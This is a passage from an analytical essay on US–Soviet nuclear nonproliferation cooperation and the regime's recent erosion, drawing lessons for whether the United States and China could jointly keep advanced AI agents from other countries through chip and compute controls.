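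Five years later, in August 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Nixon administration did not encourage him. Both superpowers had now considered destroying China's nuclear programme, but at different times, and by then the United States was beginning to see China as a useful counterweight to the Soviet Union.

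### The bargain over "control"

Dobrynin's complaint in 1963 concerned the dispute that delayed a non-proliferation treaty for several years. The Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that let West Germany share ownership of nuclear missiles, and the United States insisted on keeping its existing arrangements with NATO. The United States had kept nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954, and some allies had aircraft and crews that could deliver them in a war.

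The two governments began looking for acceptable wording before Harriman's trip. According to the U.S. State Department's *April 1963*, Rusk and Dobrynin discussed a draft declaration against transferring nuclear weapons that April. The United States later gave up the multilateral force, partly because most of its allies had little enthusiasm for it. By the end of 1966, the two sides had largely settled the wording of the treaty's first two articles.

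Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer the weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (Hood, 2026) summarises Article II as a commitment by the other members not to receive, make or acquire them. Neither article mentions weapons that a nuclear state keeps on an ally's territory. In the American reading, a bomb on a West German base remained under American control as long as American troops guarded it, so there had been no transfer. Allies could train to use the weapons and help plan their use, because the treaty did not mention that either. Washington held that the treaty would no longer apply if war broke out and the Americans handed the bombs over.

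In Ifri's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017), William Alberque argues that the superpowers worked closely together to write the treaty so that NATO's arrangements would be compatible with it. The PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025), from a Russian research organisation, questions whether Moscow accepted every part of those arrangements, including the training of allied crews and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. When American officials showed the Soviets their interpretation of the treaty in 1967, the Soviets did not object, but they did not expressly agree either, which left room for a later dispute. Moscow also had its own reason to avoid the subject. The PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) cites a 1991 news report in which the Hungarian prime minister said that the Soviets had stored nuclear weapons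 in his country.

Each side therefore made a concession it could accept. The Soviet Union secured its main aim, a West Germany without nuclear weapons of its own, and the United States kept the alliance practices it valued most. Nuti attributes the superpowers' cooperation mainly to Soviet strategic parity, but agrees that they colluded once they had settled the wording of Article I. *Non-Proliferation and the Dynamics of the Middle Cold War* (2007) describes the episode as in some respects a precursor of détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. This matters for the pessimistic view because it suggests that agreement on nuclear spread came before détente and may have helped bring it about.

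Holders of AI agents would need a similar compromise. The United States would probably want to run its agents in Japanese or British data centres for those countries' benefit. It would claim that the agents remained under American control, and China would have to decide whether to believe it.

### The treaty and the charge of condominium

In August 1967, the two governments presented identical drafts of the NPT to the disarmament conference in Geneva. They signed the finished treaty on 1 July 1968. Seven weeks later, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The crisis delayed the two governments' cooperation by some months but did not end it. The US Senate put off its vote until the following March, then approved the treaty, and both superpowers completed ratification in time for it to enter into force in 1970.

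Other countries saw the superpowers protecting a monopoly. China had protested bitterly since 1962 about the Soviet Union's part in the non-proliferation talks, and it denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud that would preserve the nuclear powers' advantage. President Charles de Gaulle of France, who often attacked the "double hegemony" of Washington and Moscow, rejected the test ban and refused to sign the NPT. India complained that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries that could have nuclear weapons and countries that couldn't.

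The critics were largely right. Coe and Vaynman chose the word "collusion" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and made other countries bear much of the burden. The charge also contributed to the failure of the 1963 approach, because Khrushchev feared appearing to side with Washington against another communist state.

Washington and Moscow left France and China a place among the Non-Proliferation Treaty's nuclear-weapon states. This conceded little, since France and China already had the bomb. Neither wrecked the treaty while outside it, and both joined in 1992. Washington and Moscow offered India no such place because it had not tested a device before 1967, and India has never joined.

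### How the superpowers persuaded other countries to join

A treaty that treats all non-nuclear countries alike will offer too much to some and too little to others. Daniel Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains that the superpowers dealt with this by adding private deals to the public treaty.

His model begins with two neighbouring rivals that could both build nuclear weapons. If neither does, each gets 0. If both do, each pays the cost of the weapons, *c*, and gains no advantage, for a payoff of −*c*. If only one arms, it gains influence worth *z* and gets *z* − *c*, while its rival gets −*z*. *z* measures how bitter the rivalry is. If *z* is larger than *c*, each country does better by arming, whatever the other does.

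The superpowers can change this by offering a payment, *a*, to a country that signs and threatening a punishment, *d*, if it refuses. They also threaten a second punishment, *s*, for a country that signs and is then caught cheating. A cheat escapes notice with probability *q*. In the solution Verdier concentrates on, the superpowers set

a = z − c − d and s = (z − c)q/(1 − q) + d.

The first equation means that the payment and the threat of punishment must together equal what the country would gain by arming. The second sets the punishment that makes cheating no more attractive than compliance. Suppose the rivalry is worth 10, the weapons cost 4 and the punishment for staying out is 2, so the payment must be 4. The punishment for cheating must then be 3.5 if one cheat in five escapes notice, and 8 if half do. The numbers in this example and the next are invented.

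If the superpowers punish countries more harshly for staying out of a nonproliferation agreement, they can offer less to those that join. But they must also punish cheating more harshly, because the threat brings in countries that would rather have stayed out, and those countries are the most tempted to cheat.

Verdier then adds many pairs of rivals and the effort of negotiating each deal. Suppose that ten countries would need payments of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points to give up nuclear weapons. Negotiating a treaty or a separate deal takes 2.5 points, and each country's compliance is worth 11 points to the superpowers. A treaty must give every member the same payment, so one generous enough for the eighth country would give all eight countries 8 points each, for a total of 66.5 with negotiation. Eight separate deals would take 56. The superpowers would use the fewest points to win over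 those eight countries by offering a modest treaty that satisfies the first three and making separate deals with the other five, for a total of 54. The last two countries would each take more than 11 points, so the superpowers leave them out.

Many countries fit one of these three groups. Mexico, Peru and Senegal were at peace with their neighbours, and access to nuclear fuel for research was enough to persuade them. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it tried to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a Korean reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country. Most of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies gave up the option of building nuclear weapons in return for Soviet protection. Israel, India and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

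Verdier tested the model on the dates when countries ratified the NPT, leaving out the five recognised nuclear states. His main test covered 157 countries and measured the rate at which those still outside the treaty joined it. A country in a long-running rivalry with another state joined at a rate 41 per cent lower than a similar country without one. A formal promise of defence from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. Larger and richer countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. He found no sign that governments joined because others had, since the number of countries already in the treaty made no noticeable difference.

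The result for superpower guarantees needs some caution. It appeared only after Verdier controlled for the Rio Pact, a defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members were slower to join the NPT than other countries. He has no ready explanation for this. He also counts NATO membership as a private deal, though most members had joined long before the NPT was drafted. The figures show that protected countries joined the NPT sooner, but not that the superpowers protected them to make them join.

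For the question of joint possession, Verdier's most important assumption is that the superpowers act as a single player. He leaves out how they came to agree and whether either might have been tempted to cheat. He also sees no reason why the value they placed on non-proliferation would have changed over time, whereas Coe and Vaynman, and also Nuti, try to explain why it did. His study is therefore good evidence of how two holders could manage outsiders once they are working together, but it does not show that they would keep cooperating.

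### The suppliers' group and the weak years

After India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States and the Soviet Union helped create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The other original members were Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. The members drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment whose export they would regulate.

Gheorghe credits the group with a sharp fall in sales of the most dangerous plants. Verdier is much less impressed, writing that the group soon broke up, did not meet for thirteen years, and failed to update its list even though technology was changing quickly. IAEA inspections also stayed weak. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein built up a programme that employed seven thousand people and remained hidden for nearly a decade. Verdier finds that between 1977 and 1991, countries joined the NPT at half the rate of the years before and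 after.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Sellers may have gone on withholding enrichment and reprocessing plants without meeting to discuss it, and a government can stop seeking a bomb without ratifying a treaty. Ratifications may also have fallen partly because many of the countries easiest to persuade had already joined.

According to Verdier, a split among the Western suppliers paralyzed the group. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to sell the plants for processing it. Washington and Moscow were not on opposite sides of this quarrel. Joint control of AI agents could fail in the same way if the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea, which are essential to the chip supply chain, refused to follow rules the two powers had agreed on.

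### The Kalahari test site and the consultations of the 1980s

The clearest example of joint pressure came in August 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington and several Western European governments. American intelligence confirmed the site, and the United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed the South African government not to test. France, which was building a nuclear power station for South Africa, warned of grave consequences. On 23 August, President Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test.

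After Moscow's warning, Western governments applied the pressure, because South Africa depended on them and not on the Soviet Union. Cooperating was easy for Moscow, which was hostile to the white minority government and enjoyed embarrassing the West over it. It was harder for Washington, which had to act on its rival's information against a country that some Americans still regarded as a useful anti-communist partner.

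The pressure prevented a test, but South Africa went on to build six nuclear weapons before giving them up. The historian Hal Brands, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, credits American pressure with keeping South Africa from openly revealing its capability until then.

Relations between the superpowers worsened sharply after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, but from the early 1980s American and Soviet officials met about twice a year to discuss non-proliferation. These meetings continued after Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles in late 1983. In *End of an Era*, Bidgood and Potter (2021) regard the mid-1970s and the 1980s as the model for an ambitious programme of cooperation, and note that the methods used then worked amid basic distrust, political animosity and military competition.

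Regular meetings were easier to sustain than joint action because officials could compare information about a suspicious programme without having to promise to punish anyone or reveal much about their own country's weapons. The meetings still suggest that such cooperation can continue during intense rivalry, though they don't show that either government gave up anything important to keep it going.

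### Israel, India and Pakistan

The superpowers made exceptions when a country was valuable enough to them. In 1969, President Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reached a private understanding that Israel would neither test nor openly declare its nuclear weapons, and that Washington would stop pressing it to join the NPT. The United States had recently agreed to sell Israel F-4 fighter aircraft without requiring it to sign the treaty.

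In work reviewed in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller see this as a second-best form of non-proliferation. Having failed to prevent the Israeli bomb, Washington tried to stop it from setting off a wider arms race. It later sought similar restraint from South Africa and Pakistan. An open Israeli test might well have increased the pressure on Egypt to seek a bomb. But Nuti replies that Washington put more urgent Cold War aims first in all three cases.

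Pakistan is the best evidence for his reply. In 1979, the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan because of its nuclear programme. Then Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a supply route to the fighters opposing them. The Reagan administration gave Pakistan full military aid, which continued under President George H. W. Bush until 1990. The United States still asked Pakistan not to test a nuclear weapon, but would no longer make it choose between the programme and American support.

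Moscow also made exceptions. It stayed silent after India's 1974 test partly to preserve India as a counterweight to China. After invading Afghanistan, it was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities, according to research by Balazs Szalontai that Nuti cites. Carter exempted India from American sanctions because, after 1979, Washington wanted better relations with both India and Pakistan.

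In these cases the superpowers stopped enforcing the rules firmly, which is one kind of defection. But neither gave a client a finished weapon, and neither abandoned the NPT over the other's leniency. They could be lenient because a few Israeli or Pakistani bombs made little difference to the balance between Washington and Moscow.

### How the three views fare

The record doesn't show clearly when cooperation begins. The IAEA was founded too early to fit either of the first two views, although it required little of its members. In 1963 the United States, then the stronger superpower, asked the Soviet Union for help against a Chinese bomb. The Soviets refused, even though both countries had reason to oppose the bomb, which counts against the idea that a shared interest is enough. The refusal gives the parity view little support either, because Khrushchev's difficulty was his standing in the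 communist world, and he gave no sign of waiting until Soviet forces had caught up. By 1968 the conditions that both views require were in place, so the date of the NPT doesn't favor either one.

The hopeful view has the most support on the question of which countries the cooperation restrained. West Germany, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Eastern Europe were allies of one superpower or the other, and their own patrons did much to restrain them. Pessimists would have expected the burden to fall mainly on countries without powerful allies.

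As the pessimists predicted, the main exceptions to the rules were countries that one superpower wanted to use or keep as friends, often against a rival. The pessimists also expected the whole arrangement to collapse, but it survived the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Some of its worst failures in the 1980s came from commercial quarrels among Western suppliers.

The history suggests that two rivals can agree on rules, share warnings and restrain their own clients, provided that each can make a few exceptions. It offers no evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union could have used force together. Each considered attacking China's nuclear programme but could not get the other's support. The nuclear record therefore offers very little encouragement if keeping AI agents from outsiders would require joint attacks on data centres.

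US–Soviet cooperation also did not test the pessimists' main worry, that a rival would cheat to gain a decisive advantage. Neither superpower could have won the Cold War by secretly helping a client build a bomb, so the temptation to cheat was always limited. Cheating might have brought a decisive advantage only in the superpowers' own arsenals, which the NPT did not limit.

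## What renewed rivalry has done to the nuclear regime

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a product of US-Soviet rivalry and remained in force after that rivalry ended. For about twenty-five years after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States and Russia kept working together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and China gradually joined in. All three have since given up much of that work, although each still benefits from having few nuclear-armed states in the world. They can neglect it for a while because each gets that benefit whether or not it helps with enforcement, and because a favour to one friendly country rarely does visible damage.

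### Cooperation after the Cold War

The Soviet collapse left nuclear warheads in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Washington and Moscow persuaded all three to send the warheads to Russia and join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons, and the last warheads left in 1996. The United States, Britain and Russia gave Ukraine written assurances about its borders, which Russia broke when it seized Crimea in 2014. In 1995 the NPT's members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely, when its first twenty-five-year term was about to end.

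In a January 2026 brief for the Quincy Institute, Ariel Petrovics describes how the three powers later combined sanctions and negotiations to deal with Libya, North Korea and Iran. None of these countries depended on American trade to pay for its weapons, so the pressure became serious only when Russia and China supported it.

Two votes on Iran, twenty years apart, give a rough measure of how far great-power cooperation has declined. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China in favour. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. On 9 September 2026 the board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran again, with Russia and China among the three opponents. Both can veto any action by the Council, and the Arms Control Association considers such action unlikely (*IAEA Reports Iran to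 UN Security Council*, 2026).

### Shielding a client

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after its first nuclear test, and tightened them several times up to 2017. Russia and China voted for them each time. In May 2022 they vetoed a further round. On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated breaches of the sanctions since 2009. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

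Russia had an obvious motive, because the panel was investigating its purchases of North Korean arms, which it was by then relying on for its war in Ukraine. The sanctions Russia had voted for forbid North Korea to sell any arms. China's reasons are older. It has long feared that heavy pressure could bring down the North Korean government and send refugees across the border, and Petrovics dates its calls for lighter sanctions to 2018, four years before Russia invaded Ukraine.

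The sanctions stayed in force after the veto because they have no expiry date. The Council had to renew the panel every year, however, so a single permanent member could end it. Later in 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to prevent a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. If one of the other parties complained of a serious Iranian breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China couldn't veto their return, but they refused to recognise the sanctions, and the procedure couldn't compel either country to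 enforce them.

Two holders of AI agents would face both difficulties when they set up an inspectorate. If its mandate needed regular renewal, either holder could end it by withholding consent. A permanent mandate would avoid the first difficulty, but the holders would still have to act on what the inspectors found.

Russia and China also grew closer to Iran. Petrovics notes that China more than doubled its imports of Iranian oil after 2020 and backed Iran's entry into groupings such as BRICS, while Russia signed a strategic partnership treaty with Iran. Neither is known to have given Iran or North Korea a finished nuclear weapon, which would be the worst kind of defection. Their conduct is closer to ceasing to enforce nonproliferation rules, but it also makes enforcement harder for other countries.

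### Exempting a favoured partner

The United States made its most important exception to the nuclear regime's rules in the calm years after the Cold War. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that the United States would cooperate with India on civil nuclear energy. India had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The Nuclear Suppliers Group barred nuclear sales to any country that kept some of its nuclear facilities closed to inspectors, as India did.

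In September 2008, after much American lobbying, the group agreed to exempt India. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but not its military ones. The group decides by consensus, so the exemption needed Russian and Chinese consent. The United States hoped that India would help to balance China, but the exemption also suited other exporters, including Russia, which was already building reactors in India.

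Toby Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, groups the exemption with China's past supplies to Pakistan's weapons programme, Russia's suspected help for North Korea, and China's continuing work on Pakistani power reactors, which he says breaks the suppliers' rules. He grants that none of these was fatal to the regime, and thinks this is probably because they mostly concerned countries outside the treaty and because no great power had abandoned the principle that nuclear weapons shouldn't spread.

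His explanation is plausible, but the harm from an exception can appear much later. As Dalton points out, the Pakistani programme that Washington overlooked in the 1980s became a source of technology for the bomb programmes of North Korea, Iran and Libya. The technology mattered as well as the politics, because Pakistan's network sold designs and parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium in plants that are much easier to hide than a reactor.

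### Leaving a joint deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran was the most ambitious joint effort of the post-Cold War period. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany all joined it. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to accept close inspection and to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a weapon.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. He thought it was a bad deal because it didn't cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups, and because some of its limits would expire. Great-power rivalry can't explain the withdrawal, since Russia and China wanted to keep the agreement, as did America's European allies.

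Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure. Petrovics finds that Russia's support for efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons began to falter after the American withdrawal and largely collapsed after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

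### The use of force against Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Russia and China voted against the finding. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes.

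In the 1960s neither superpower had the other's support for an attack on China's nuclear programme, and neither attacked. In 2025 the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme without support from its rivals. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, but inspectors lost track of the uranium. The IAEA has said it believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent remains at one site, and it doesn't know how much of the rest survived.

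The attacks also gave Iran a new argument against inspections. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that the 2025 war began a day after the agency's board issued its finding, and the 2026 war began a day after the agency reported renewed activity near the bombed sites. The timing doesn't prove that either report caused an attack, and Israel had surely planned its strikes long before. But a government in Iran's position would have good reason to worry that inspectors were helping its enemies choose targets, which is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

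Russia and China joined Iran in denying that the IAEA board's September 2026 resolution had any legal basis. In November the three countries told the board that inspections could fully resume only when the fighting had ended, the threats had stopped and Iran had convincing guarantees against new attacks, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. Meanwhile, the agency reported that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had told it about before the first war, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

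The powers were already split before the bombing began in June 2025, since Russia and China had opposed the finding against Iran. But the bombing made Iran much easier for them to defend to the rest of the world, because a country that had been evading inspectors' questions had now been bombed by two nuclear-armed states.

### New START and the two review conferences

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each to inspect the other's bases. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. For the first time since 1972, no binding limits apply to the two countries' strategic arsenals, as the president of the UN General Assembly said in UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

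The lapse affects third countries because it weakens the disarmament promise in Article VI of the NPT. BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate, though they were meant to reinforce one another. A state that sees the disarmament promise weaken has less reason to accept obligations such as stricter inspections of its own reactors.

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document by consensus. In August 2022 Russia alone blocked agreement, objecting to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The next conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, also ended without agreement.

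The main obstacle to agreement was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). American diplomats insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that he had no consensus and did not put the draft forward. He then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Negotiators had already cut two paragraphs, on North Korea's weapons and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected.

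Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear states still worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their own weapons. At the same conference, American and Chinese officials publicly accused each other of bad faith over arms control. This is probably the worst combination for outsiders, because the five were defending their shared privilege while neglecting the work that is supposed to justify it. Chatham House expects many other treaty members to conclude that the five now care about the treaty only as a way to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

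A failed conference is weak evidence of rivalry, though. The 1990 and 2005 conferences also ended without an agreed document, although relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly good at the time. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that the deadlocks of 2015, 2022 and 2026 were each over a single regional issue. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, replies that the dispute over Iran doesn't fully account for the latest failure, because the draft had serious shortcomings.

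Rivalry doesn't have to produce deadlock. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus at the 1985 NPT review conference, even though their arsenals were near their Cold War peak and Israel had earlier bombed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA inspection.

### From two powers to three

The nuclear regime had two leading powers during the Cold War and now has three, which makes exceptions more tempting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a favour to a friend is worth 2 points to the power that grants it but does 5 points of damage to the regime, shared equally among the leading powers. With two powers, the one granting the favour bears 2.5 points of the damage and does better to refrain. With three, it bears only about 1.7 points and comes out ahead. But if all three grant such a favour, each gains 2 points and bears 5 points of damage, a net loss of 3. If the regime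 was originally worth 20 points to each power, each would still be left with 17, so all three would continue to benefit from the regime while weakening it. Real damage is rarely spread so evenly.

Client states have also become harder to pressure. During the Cold War, most countries that might have wanted a bomb depended on one superpower or the other. North Korea can now sell weapons to Russia, so it has less to fear from China, and China has less reason to use up goodwill on demands that Russia will undercut. When Russia and China act together, as they did over Iran, neither is alone in refusing to enforce the rules.

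Arms control runs into a problem of arithmetic. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. Two rivals can both be satisfied with equal numbers. But if Washington wants to match the other two combined, and Moscow wants to match Washington, they need

a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a.

The United States can match Russia and China combined while Russia matches the United States only if China has no warheads. If all three had 1,500 warheads each, Washington would build up to 3,000. Moscow would do the same, and Washington would then want 4,500. According to Petrovics, current American plans aim for superiority over Russia and China together.

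A government could escape this race by deciding that it needs only enough weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, however many its rivals have. That is harder if a rival is building missile defences, as the United States is, because they could stop a small retaliatory strike. So technology is part of why the old limits have become hard to restore.

The three also disagree about who should take part in talks. The United States proposes talks among several nuclear powers. China replies that the country with the largest arsenal is trying to shift its responsibility onto others, and at the 2026 conference its representative said China had no interest in joining. The sizes of the arsenals partly support China's objection. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian, as Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation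 talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports. That leaves about 1,200 for the other seven nuclear-armed states together. Equal limits for all three would either require very deep American and Russian cuts or allow China to build many more weapons.

The United States and China could begin joint control of AI agents by themselves. But that would exclude Russia, which has a huge nuclear arsenal and a veto in the Security Council, and has shown over North Korea that it will use that veto to stop a monitoring body.

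### American allies and the bomb

The countries most likely to seek nuclear weapons used to be American adversaries such as Iraq and Libya. Many of the countries where people now openly debate getting them are American friends. Dalton lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. They fear Russia, China or North Korea, and they are no longer sure the United States would defend them. Dalton thinks the Trump administration has made this worse by treating alliances as transactions.

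Some American and allied writers argue that Washington should accept a few more friendly nuclear states, because well-armed allies could defend themselves and leave the United States free to concentrate on China. Dalton answers with an objection from William Foster, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s. Foster doubted that Washington could choose which countries got the bomb, or stay out of a war in which its friends might use one.

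Poland would be unlikely to go without nuclear weapons if Germany had them, and a Japanese bomb would probably push South Korea towards its own. Russia and China might then arm their allies in the same way. Russia has already moved towards this by stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus. A new nuclear state would also risk sabotage, sanctions or attack for years, until its arsenal was large enough to survive a first strike. Dalton estimates that this would take perhaps a hundred weapons.

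The United States used to restrain its allies by threatening to withdraw its protection. Dalton thinks this threat has lost much of its force because allies already think they might be abandoned. This is a serious weakness in any arrangement that relies on holders to control their own clients, since the threat works only while clients still believe they are protected.

The danger is real, but so far it is mostly talk. None of the six countries has announced a weapons programme, and Dalton cautions that public debate may not reflect what their leaders think. Governments can also talk about a bomb to get firmer promises from Washington.

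### Why there are still nine

The number of nuclear-armed states has been nine since North Korea's first test in 2006. It did not rise when the United States left the Iran agreement, when Russia invaded Ukraine or when New START expired. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the NPT and the institutions around it with preventing a world of thirty or forty nuclear states.

Many people expected the war in Ukraine to convince smaller countries that they needed a bomb, since Ukraine had given up the warheads on its soil and Russia later invaded. Some scholars expected the war to strengthen restraint instead, and events in the first year gave this view some support. Finland and Sweden responded by applying to join NATO rather than starting weapons programmes. In November 2022 China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and the G20 countries, including Russia, declared such threats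 inadmissible. Yet Sweden, which joined NATO in 2024, is still on Dalton's list.

The count of nine is also a poor measure of the last few years, because building a bomb takes a long time. A government that decided to build one in 2022 or 2025 might have nothing to test until the 2030s. Other indicators have already worsened. Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026) cites a scientific report which finds that every nuclear arsenal except Israel's is expected to grow or could grow. The article also reports that, since the United States attacked Iran and Venezuela, interest has grown in the bomb, which is seen as the only sure protection against attack. Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) reports that Iran is considering whether to leave the NPT.

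Renewed rivalry caused only part of the damage. It best explains why Russia turned to North Korea and why New START had no successor. But India received its exemption when rivalry was mild, and the United States withdrew from the Iran agreement against the wishes of both friends and rivals. North Korea accounts for much of the demand for nuclear weapons in South Korea and Japan, and it would frighten them even if Washington and Beijing got on well. Rivalry has mainly made the damage harder to repair. The powers were able to respond together to an Iranian breach in 2006 but not in 2026.

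Petrovics argues that cooperation still serves the United States, Russia and China. If Russia and China protect Iran and North Korea, they may end up with nuclear-armed American allies on their borders. The United States has already committed to spending $1.7 trillion on its arsenal over thirty years, and outbuilding two rivals at once would add heavily to that cost. The NPT and the Security Council also give all three countries a legal status that they would lose if the system collapsed. Petrovics adds that fear, rather than friendship, has often led rivals to reach nuclear agreements in tense times.

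The argument shows that all three would be better off if they cooperated, but each would like the others to go first. The historical examples are mixed too. The latest arms control treaty between Washington and Moscow, New START, dates from 2010, when the two governments were trying to improve relations. As a first step, Petrovics recommended that Washington accept a Russian offer to keep to New START's limits for another year. Washington let the treaty expire the following month, and at the review conference that spring Russia and China were still urging Washington to accept the offer.

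## How AI agents differ from nuclear weapons as something to share and to deny

AI agents differ from nuclear weapons in what a country needs to make them, how easily they spread, how fast they improve, who owns them, and whether they do only what they are told. Some of these differences would help the United States and China keep agents from everyone else while making it harder for the two to trust each other. They would also have less time to correct a mistake than nuclear powers have had. The nuclear regime has survived much neglect partly because bombs take years to build and change slowly. A great power can ignore a friendly country's programme for a decade and face only one more nuclear state as a result.

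### Chips instead of uranium

Training an advanced AI model requires thousands of specialised chips, much as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty based on controlling those chips. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would stop every country, including them, from developing superintelligence. Two powers that instead held advanced AI jointly could use many of the same measures to deny it to everyone else. Governments would look for existing chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use, demanding inspections and listening to whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory, which is practical because so few companies can make them.

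Advanced AI agents could be easier to deny to other countries than nuclear weapons, because the facilities needed to build them are harder to hide. Many countries have uranium, and a centrifuge plant can be hard to find even when inspectors know it exists. A data centre that can train a leading model may use as much electricity as a city, which makes it difficult to conceal, at least while training needs many chips in one place.

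Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas the chips that run a translation service this week could train an agent next week. The holders would therefore have to know both where an outsider's chips were and what they were being used for. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic, and requiring approval and monitoring for any run above 10²² FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed ban threshold.

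The limit would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms get the same capability from less computation. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, an outsider could train a model as good as R1 within the limit after two years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen that quickly. Because algorithms keep improving, Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on them too.

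Chips also give the United States power over China. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, cites a Federal Reserve analysis that puts the American share of global AI computing power at about 74 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly sixteen times China's. Chinese chips are improving, but their software is unstable and badly documented, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. China's abundant electricity lets it run less efficient chips, but can't make up for the advanced chips it lacks.

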